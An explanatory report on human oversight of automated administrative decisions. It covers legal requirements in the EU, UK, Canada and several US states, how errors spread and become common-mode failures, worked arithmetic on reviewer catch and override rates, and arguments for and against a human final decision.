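# Human oversight of automated decisions: staffing, error propagation and common-mode failure

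## How automated decisions are checked and how errors spread

Human oversight of automated decisions means people monitoring, checking and, when necessary, changing what software decides about other people. Benefit agencies, tax offices, hospitals, insurers, banks and employers all use such software. An automated decision is one that software makes about a case, or effectively determines, using fixed rules or a trained model. An automated check is software that tests a case, a record or another system's output and passes, flags or blocks it.

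Automated decisions don't require artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, includes programs that follow predefined rules. A simple kind is data matching, in which a program compares two sets of records and reports where they disagree. A program also settles a decision in practice when an official signs whatever the screen shows. If the official accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS treats the decision as equivalent to an automated one, and some writers call the arrangement "quasi-automation".

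The legal terms are narrower. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, also excludes software that only applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. But such a rule, if badly written, can still harm the people it is applied to, so the wider sense is more useful for tracing errors.

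"Oversight" has a narrow and a wide meaning. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses it narrowly, for human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use it more widely and describe at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers and managers watch aggregate results and redesign or retrain the system. In a third layer, compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In every layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

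### One case, from record to appeal

A hypothetical claimant receives housing benefit and declares her earnings each month. The agency's software compares her declarations with tax records, finds a discrepancy and records that she owes a repayment.

The case begins with data: her declaration, her employer's report to the tax office, and the identity number that joins the two. At this stage a clerk can ask for a missing payslip, correct a mistyped figure or refuse to join records that may belong to different people. The EU's AI Act places a duty here on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under Article 26, in the text the European Commission publishes, deployers of high-risk AI systems must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control those data. The qualification matters in this example, because the tax office holds the earnings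 record and the benefit agency only reads it. (The Act covers AI systems, so a plain matching program may fall outside it altogether.)

Next the software applies its rule and produces a result. Nobody examines the claimant's case at this stage, but staff have already chosen the rule and the size of gap that triggers a debt. They can also program the software to refer some cases to a person. The EDPS gives the example of welfare software that refers cases where income records conflict with declared income, and warns that a system may fail to refer a doubtful case unless its designers gave it a way to do so. While the system runs, staff can monitor its output and shut it down. Article 14 of the AI Act, also in the Commission's text, provides for a stop button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems. The ICO does not count designing the software as meaningful human involvement, because design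 happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person.

Then comes human review. Final human review means that a person examines each automated decision and can change it before it takes effect. In the example, a caseworker could open the payslips, telephone the claimant, and then confirm the debt, reduce it or cancel it. Whether the caseworker can really do so depends on the job as much as on the screen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, is the source of four conditions that the EDPS adopts:

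- the system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override;
- the reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate the decision;
- the reviewer has agency, and so can override when that is appropriate;
- the reviewer has intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decision to be fair.

The ICO asks for much the same and adds suitable training. It also expects reviewers to meet its criteria in every decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody reviewed remain solely automated. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, including disregard, override or reverse an output, and ties the oversight measures to the risk and context. It does not require a person to examine every case, although for remote biometric identification it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone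 acts on it.

In selective review, people examine only some automated decisions, which the organisation chooses by risk, by the system's confidence or at random. Writers often describe people as "in", "on" or "over" the loop, which roughly means that they take part in each decision, supervise the running system or govern it from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering these roles by stakes, with people over the loop for approval, on the loop for monitoring, and in the loop for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable groups.

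After review, the agency sends the claimant a demand and starts to deduct money from her benefit. An official can still suspend the deduction or repay the money, but this means reversing an action already taken. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think that its use presents a risk as defined in the Act, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Such logs can help an agency find other people whom the system treated the same way.

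The last step is appeal. When a significant decision is solely automated, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In the EU, deployers must tell people when they use one of the AI Act's listed high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. An appeal can correct the claimant's debt, but only if she appeals, and she may have gone without the money in the meantime. An appeal also cannot turn an automated decision into a reviewed one, because the ICO requires the human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision.

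The UK provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), and the ICO consulted on its guidance afterwards. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

### How one error reaches many people

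Error propagation is the spread of a single error, and it happens in two ways that call for different repairs.

One way errors spread is by repetition. Suppose the agency's program counts a one-off back payment as regular monthly income. Everyone who receives a back payment then gets a false debt, for as long as the rule stays in place. A caseworker who sees these files one at a time may find each of them plausible, because nothing in a single file shows that thousands of others have the same fault. The pattern appears in aggregate, in what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer. Correcting one claimant's debt doesn't change the rule, so the agency has to change it and then reopen every case it affected.

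Errors can also spread by transmission. Suppose instead that the rule is sound and the employer filed another worker's wages under the claimant's number. Only one record is wrong, but the benefit agency records a debt because of it, the housing office refuses her a transfer because of the debt, and a lender declines a loan for the same reason. Each later step may apply its own rule perfectly. The ICO similarly notes that an automated freeze on a bank account may have knock-on effects elsewhere. The repair starts with the original record but must also cover every copy, because correcting the source does not by itself reverse the refusals that relied on it. The two ways can also combine, when a faulty rule creates thousands of false debts and each one is passed on to other offices.

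Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014) defines the engineering term as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components in the same manner because of a single event or cause. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, uses a companion term, common cause failures, for failures of items that would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that such failures reduce the value of redundancy. In the claimant's case, the agency might add a second program to test every debt before the letter goes out. If that program reads the same tax record as the first, it will pass the false debt, and so will a caseworker who consults only that record, because all three checks rely on the same source.

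Failures can overlap without being total. Correlated errors are errors that two systems or checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Algorithmic monoculture is the use by many decision-makers of the same algorithm, or of algorithms built on the same components. If one lender wrongly rejects an applicant, the next lender may then make the same error. Fallback staffing means the trained people available to do the work when the automated system is down or nobody can trust its results.

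A human checker who relies on the machine can make the same errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, takes its formal definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of error. Commission errors occur when people follow a wrong output, as when a caseworker confirms the claimant's false debt. Omission errors occur when people overlook a problem because the software did not detect it, such as an underpayment that was never flagged.

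### The errors left after review

Three quantities determine whether final human review reduces the number of wrong decisions. The system's error rate, e, is the share of all cases that it decides wrongly. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct. The wrongful-override rate, f, is the share of the system's right decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. Reviewers miss e(1 − c) of all cases and spoil a further (1 − e)f, so the share of wrong decisions after review is

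e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical example, a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 2% wrong. Reviewers examine every case, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions.

| | System was right (98,000) | System was wrong (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer leaves or restores the right result | 97,020 | 1,200 |
| Final decision is wrong | 980 | 800 |

Without review, 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions would be wrong. Reviewers who examine every case correct 1,200 of these errors but also reverse 980 correct decisions. This leaves 1,780 wrong decisions, 220 fewer than without review. Of the 2,180 decisions that reviewers reverse, 45% were right.

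Review reduces errors only while ec is larger than (1 − e)f. With the figures above, the wrongful-override rate has to stay below about 1.2%. At 1.5%, reviewers would spoil 1,470 decisions, and the total of 2,270 errors would be higher than with no review. If the software instead got 10% of cases wrong, reviewers with a 1% wrongful-override rate would cut 10,000 errors to 4,900. So the more accurate the software is, the fewer wrongful overrides reviewers can make before review adds more errors than it removes.

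The catch rate, c, and the wrongful-override rate, f, also tend to move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection, the theory of how people tell a signal from noise, where c corresponds to the hit rate and f to the false-alarm rate. A manager who tells staff to be more suspicious will probably raise both. Better information, or more time with each file, may raise c without raising f.

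The formula counts every error as equally bad, which is seldom true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models as overseers, weights missed errors and false alarms separately before adding them. In the invented example, if a missed error is twice as bad as a wrongful override, review looks much better, with a weighted total of 2,580 against 4,000 without review. If a wrongful override is twice as bad as a missed error, review does harm, with a total of 2,760 against 2,000.

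An average catch rate also doesn't show whether the missed errors share a cause. The 800 missed errors might be scattered mistakes, or they might all come from the back-payment rule, with reviewers catching all other errors. The formula gives the same total either way, but in the second case one change to the rule would remove all 800.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

Some people think a person should make the final decision, because a person can respond to circumstances the rules did not foresee and can answer for the result. Others think routine human review costs too much for what it adds, since most of the work is confirming decisions that were already right. Another concern is that everyone who relies on the same system shares its errors, however many people sign the results. Advocates of selective review want people to examine only the cases where their attention is likely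 to matter and leave the rest to software.

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as what an official owes to the person affected. A good deal of it turns on facts:

- Do reviewers catch the system's errors, and how many right decisions do they spoil?
- How much of the saving from automation does review consume?
- What happens to the people affected when an organisation keeps a check in place without enough staff to carry it out?
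- Does a second system, or a second reader, fail on different cases from the first?
- If a shared system stops or proves unreliable, can enough trained people take over the work?

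## The case for a human final decision

Supporters of a human final decision want a person to decide before the output takes effect, because once an agency has cut a benefit or an insurer has refused a treatment, an official can only undo harm that has already begun. The EDPS describes real-time oversight, which happens before an output takes effect, as "the critical window in which a human operator can still review the system's behaviour". Supporters also argue that a person can find facts missing from the data, answer for the result and hear the person affected, and may make different mistakes from the machine. The EDPS is more cautious, treating oversight as one safeguard among several and saying that no single model of oversight suits every system.

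### Facts outside the record

A program can use only the facts its designers planned for. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that reviews claimants' documents and is given a case of undocumented hardship. In the housing-benefit example, suppose the claimant's employer reported her wages to the tax office and then went bankrupt without paying them. The program has no field for unpaid wages, but a caseworker who telephones her will quickly learn that she was never paid.

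This argument holds only if the caseworker looks beyond the tax record that the program used. Human review can also be the only way to add new facts to a case. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a firm that rejected someone for incomplete information would not have had to accept the missing information until that person asked for human review.

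### Someone to answer for the result

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), a conceptual paper that reports no data, argues that "automation without accountability can become a highly efficient form of domination." It holds that after a wrongful decision, someone must explain what happened, accept responsibility and provide a way to correct it.

An official who must put her name to a decision has to find reasons for it beforehand, and the person affected knows whom to ask. One objection is that a court can hold an organisation liable even if no employee examined the case, but supporters can reply that such rulings usually come late and help only people who sue.

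The argument fails if the official has no power over the result. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to standardise school grades, and by the EDPS's account about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the model, so blaming the group's members for the grades would make little sense. The EDPS compares such blame to the label "pilot error", which can hide poor training, bad procedures and confusing controls, and it warns organisations against using a reviewer to deflect responsibility.

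### A hearing for the person affected

Ahn also argues that a useful or even correct outcome is unjust if the people it affects had no chance to give their view and challenge errors. On this view, the agency owes the housing-benefit claimant a chance to speak even if its figure for her debt is right, so evidence that reviewers catch few errors would not refute the argument.

The case for a human final decision would fail if nobody could use the hearing. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, argues that an appeal is of little use unless people can find out why the decision went against them, look for the mistake and raise an objection that bears on the result. Thornhill also wants organisations to record what their reviewers considered.

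Final human review does not provide a hearing by itself, since a caseworker can confirm debts without speaking to anyone. To provide one, the agency would have to invite the claimant to respond before it decides, or at least wait to collect the money until someone has heard her. Colorado's October draft moved some way towards this. It would have required firms to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data behind it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*.

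### A second judgement

People and software have different weaknesses, so their errors may fall on different cases. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a critical decision. The two can work in sequence, with one confirming or challenging the other's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other concluded. Working in parallel keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. The EDPS similarly suggests that, where time allows, operators of automated systems record their own decision before they see the system's.

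A hypothetical example shows what independent review could achieve. Software gets 2% of 100,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. A person who works without seeing its answers gets 10% wrong, and their errors are statistically independent. Both are wrong on 200 cases, and when they agree, they are right 99.8% of the time. But they disagree on 11,600 cases, and the person is wrong on 9,800 of those. If the person's answer always prevailed, there would be 10,000 wrong decisions instead of the software's 2,000.

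This argument supports an independent second look, with more evidence and time for disagreements. It does not show that the human's answer should automatically override the machine's. To show that, supporters need the arguments from context, responsibility and hearing, or evidence that the reviewer is better than the machine at the disputed cases.

### What the laws require

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 does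 not describe the reviewer, but 2018 guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities say that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The word "solely" can let organisations avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of an otherwise automatic process. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

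The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems even when a person makes the decision. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act specifies the number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance from their faces on camera. Article 14 requires two people to verify each such match separately. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where such systems are especially useful, if legislators consider it disproportionate. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of these requirements to 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and the other listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

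Canada and Arizona come closer to this view, because each requires a person to decide certain cases before the result takes effect. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments and covers rule-based software as well as AI, sorts systems into four impact levels. A human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, while software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lowest. Arizona's law on health-insurance denials, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, so the physician's time goes to decisions that could deprive a patient of care.

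In the UK, the ICO's draft test of meaningful involvement also requires review before the decision takes effect, but an organisation can forgo meaningful involvement if it provides the safeguards for solely automated decisions. California gives firms a similar choice. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note on the state's privacy regulations, sets out a three-part test that applies from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a firm whose reviewers pass the test has a good argument that the rules do not apply to it. A firm they do cover must generally let people opt out of the technology. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California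 Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* describes one exception, for firms that offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

Firms cannot avoid Colorado's law this way. The state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law adopted the detailed rules in November 2026. Under these rules, a tool may "materially influence" a decision, and so fall under the Act, if the person responsible for the decision reviews its output, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A hiring program is therefore not exempt just because a manager chooses whom to interview, if the manager interviews mainly the applicants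 it ranked highest.

Yet Colorado does not require a person to approve each decision. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the company using the system must offer "meaningful human review" only after an adverse outcome, only if the affected person requests it, and only to the extent commercially reasonable. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists the statutory conditions for that review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limits and main factors, and must not default to that output.

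The words "commercially reasonable" matter for staffing. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) lists cost and the availability of reviewers among the factors in the August draft. Under that wording, a firm with few reviewers might have found it easier to refuse a review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules spell out when companies can decline a request.

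It is uncertain when enforcement will start. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an order blocking it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked that duties begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules and objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

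| Rule | When a person takes part | What the reviewer needs | Reviewers per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, if a contract or consent permits a solely automated decision | Authority, competence, all relevant data (2018 guidelines) | Left open |
| EU AI Act | While a high-risk system is in use | Competence, training, authority, support | Two for remote biometric identification, otherwise left open |
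| Canada's directive | Before the decision, at the two highest impact levels | Power to make the final decision | One decision-maker at least |
| UK regulator's draft test | Before the decision takes effect | Means and authority to override, information, training | Left open |
| California | Before the decision, or on appeal | Ability to interpret the output, other relevant information, authority | Left open |
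| Colorado | On request, after an adverse outcome | Training, authority, primary evidence, information about the system | Left open |
| Arizona | Before a denial on medical necessity | Independent medical judgement | One, the medical director |

None of the tests in the table sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Colorado's August draft gave firms 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A firm could meet both deadlines and still give its reviewer only two minutes to examine the file.

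### The answer to rubber-stamping

A reviewer who signs whatever appears on the screen provides few of these benefits. Supporters of human review accept this and blame it on the conditions in which many reviewers work.

The EDPS describes such conditions in Poland, where public employment services used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. To a supporter, this shows what happens when an organisation appoints reviewers without giving them time or permission to review. Without the advisers, the algorithm alone would have decided how much help each job seeker received.

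The number of overrides does not show whether reviewers are exercising independent judgement. If software is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time. In Spain, an external audit found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgement. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants in Colorado's October hearing raised the question of whether regulators should judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome.

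Airport security uses a better test, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners which ones they found or missed. The EDPS recommends it mainly as a way to keep people alert when real failures are rare. Because the employer knows where the fictional threats are, it can also measure what share of them screeners catch. A benefit agency could do the same with invented files that contain known errors.

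The EDPS also says reviewers need stable contracts, fair pay, and time that matches the difficulty of the judgement. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. The EDPS says training should include cases in which the system failed, since seeing failures first-hand can reduce automation bias. It adds that managers must not punish people for overriding the system, and that outside auditors should examine how far staff depend on it.

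Reviewing only a sample would be cheaper, and the EDPS accepts that it may be necessary where volumes are high. But the EDPS objects that sampling, as it describes the practice, finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases are not sampled may have no immediate route to redress.

Supporters therefore treat a poor catch rate as a reason to spend more on review. Green counters that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. The supporters' reply to the charge of rubber-stamping holds only if reviewers with enough time, training and authority catch substantially more errors without overturning as many correct decisions. The EDPS adds that even good reviewers do not justify deploying a defective system, because its errors may be too subtle for a trained person to notice.

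## The case against routine human final review

Opponents of a human final decision argue that careful review uses up much of the staff time that automation is usually meant to save. A caseworker who reads the tax record, the payslips and the claimant's letters closely enough to find an error repeats much of the work of making the decision. If she only glances at the screen and signs, the agency keeps its saving, but she finds few errors. Giving her more time on each case, as supporters propose in answer to the charge of rubber-stamping, therefore reduces the saving.

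The dilemma gets worse as software improves. In the earlier invented example, the software got 2% of 100,000 cases wrong and reviewers caught 60% of the errors, so they read about 83 files for each error they corrected. If the software got only 0.2% wrong, they would read about 833.

### When checking is easier than deciding

Checking a decision often takes less work than making it, contrary to what the dilemma assumes. A program may search millions of tax records to find the one that conflicts with a claimant's declaration, and a caseworker can then compare the two documents in a minute. If the screen shows them side by side, with names, dates of birth and pay periods lined up, she can review the match carefully and quickly.

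But a good display helps only with errors that the evidence on it can reveal. The caseworker may notice that the two records belong to different people with similar names, but she can't tell from them that the employer never paid the wages. When the program finds no discrepancy, it has nothing to show her, so she would have to repeat the search to be sure that it missed nothing.

Predictions are harder to check. If software rates a defendant as likely to miss a court date, no document in the file can settle whether the rating is right. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one oneself. Agencies adopt such tools because the tools predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to recognise when the tools are wrong, a point Green takes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation".

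*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the output. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports from his own research that people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. This favours showing reviewers the evidence rather than just a result. The dilemma is therefore most severe for predictions and for facts outside the record, and much less severe where software can point to the documents behind its result.

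### Green's argument

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume, without evidence, that people can do the checking.

Green rejects this assumption. He argues that restricting solely automated decisions fails because adding a nominal reviewer is enough to comply. Officials with real discretion do change results, but Green reads the research as showing that they often make them worse. On meaningful involvement, he argues that most high-stakes settings already allow overrides without producing better outcomes, that explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and that automation bias persists after training.

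Green then asks why a policymaker would want overrides. If the algorithm is inaccurate, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If it ignores something that matters to the decision, the agency should add the missing factor or stop using it. Green argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems, because appointing a reviewer lets the agency keep using the algorithm without fixing it and still tell the public that the system is safe.

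Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He overstates the contradiction, since a court can let scores influence some sentences and still find that a score made no difference to a particular one. But he is right that the judge's discretion did not make COMPAS more accurate.

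Finally, Green holds that the leaders who bought and deployed a facial-recognition system in Detroit were more responsible for a wrongful arrest than the staff who acted on its output. Police wrongly arrested a Black man after the system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer were both disciplined, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

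Supporters of human review can dispute the first step without denying the other two. Green himself reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous scores from a predictive model, and he says it is an open question how far oversight can improve. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* describes another case suggesting that review can help when a system is bad enough. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS software to flag fraud. Of the 40,195 claims that the algorithm alone flagged, about 85% were not fraudulent, compared with roughly 44% of those flagged when people worked with the system. The two groups of claims may have differed, and 44% is still a terrible error rate, but the comparison gives no reason to remove human reviewers.

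The other steps in the argument don't depend on reviewers doing their work badly. Green says that oversight policies would shift blame from agency leaders even if reviewers caught errors reliably, and that good review would make an unjust system harder to oppose. These are reasons to stop treating the presence of a reviewer as an excuse, but they don't show that an agency with a sound system should go without a reviewer.

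### Institutional oversight

Green wants to move the main check to an earlier point, when an agency decides whether to use an algorithm at all. He calls this institutional oversight, and he does not propose letting algorithms run alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task and its stakes. Green would let the algorithm decide alone, or nearly alone, only when the decision needs little discretion and rigorous, transparent tests support the algorithm. When the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps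 them.

If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must test them too. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will do the job. The housing-benefit agency could run its test with invented files and publish the share of errors reviewers caught before it sends the first letter. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system.

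In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on a surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a version of the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to public comments.

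The main difficulty with the remedy is that approval comes before the system handles any real claims. Caseworkers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they will in their ordinary work, which is partly why Green asks for monitoring. A council may also approve a tool that burdens groups with little voting power. Even a well-chosen system will sometimes misjudge an individual, and no approval process can detect that error.

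### Comparing software with people

Some writers would accept more automation than Green. They start from the faults of human judgement and ask why a person should make the final decision when software performs better.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, examine one of these faults, inconsistency. They distinguish noise, the variability of judgements that ought to be the same, from bias, the average of people's errors. Their newspaper essay, excerpted in Bownds's blog post *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), describes a 1981 study that asked 208 US federal judges to choose sentences for the same 16 cases. Labaree (2021), who reposted the essay under the same title, reports that two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years, when the average sentence was seven years. Insurance underwriters who priced the same risk differed by 55% on average.

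Most software returns the same answer when given the same file twice. Final review by caseworkers whose judgements vary can undo that consistency, so that two claimants with identical records owe different amounts because different caseworkers saw their files. For numerical judgements, the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a program overstates every debt by £30, while caseworkers who calculate by hand are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of £50. The program's mean squared error is 900 and the caseworkers' is 2,500, so the program is better by this measure.

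The same numbers also support the opposing argument. The caseworkers' errors cancel out across claimants, but the program overcharges everybody and would continue to until someone changed it. Consistency is worth having only if the consistent answer is acceptable. A law-review notice, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the book's discussion of algorithms glosses over how AI systems work. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein himself accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or the outcome they predict, already reflect it.

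Sunstein also argues from accuracy. His lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a bail study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that used the same data judges had at the hearing. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released many high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor. The study compares the algorithm with unaided judges, so it doesn't measure what a judge would add by reviewing the algorithm's results. Sunstein concedes that people may do better when a case depends on local knowledge the algorithm lacks, which is the kind of information supporters of review want caseworkers to look for.

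In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai apply this comparison to government. They point out that officials get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and that committees fall into groupthink. They argue that an agency should ask whether software would work better than its existing procedure, not whether the software is perfect. Speed is part of that comparison. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), they cite the US tax service's early 2022 estimate that it had a backlog of up to 35 million returns from the previous year. To use software, they say, an agency needs relevant, current data and a goal it can specify precisely, and it must verify that the software improves on existing practice.

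Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this sort of reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and find it far too optimistic for decisions about people, which they say involve special emotional and moral considerations. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies hold great power because people expect them to respond to changing conditions with expertise, so an agency that hands its judgement to software weakens its claim to that power. These objections carry little weight against a program that adds up monthly earnings, but they apply when an official has to decide whether a family's hardship is exceptional.

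In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and effects on society at large. He concludes that none supports a general right. On accuracy, he notes that American courts require only a process that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, and he argues that machines will often make fewer errors on tasks that both humans and machines could do. His examples include Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city gave up the tool and returned to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes.

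Huq tentatively proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the common standards of its industry. He would limit machine decisions to high-volume predictions with enough historical data, and exclude moral and causal questions. He recommends frequent audits to address automation bias, because individual complaints are too erratic a safeguard.

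A tool can meet this standard and still be wrong about somebody. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it. An audit might have counted her case as one of a tolerable number of errors. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging such rules by how individualised and uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. Under that approach, good average performance would not be enough to justify refusing someone housing assistance.

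### Appeals instead of prior review

Opponents of routine review can answer that Taylor needed an appeal, which did not require staff to read every other applicant's file. Appeals let staff spend their time on disputed cases, and the person appealing often provides facts the software lacked.

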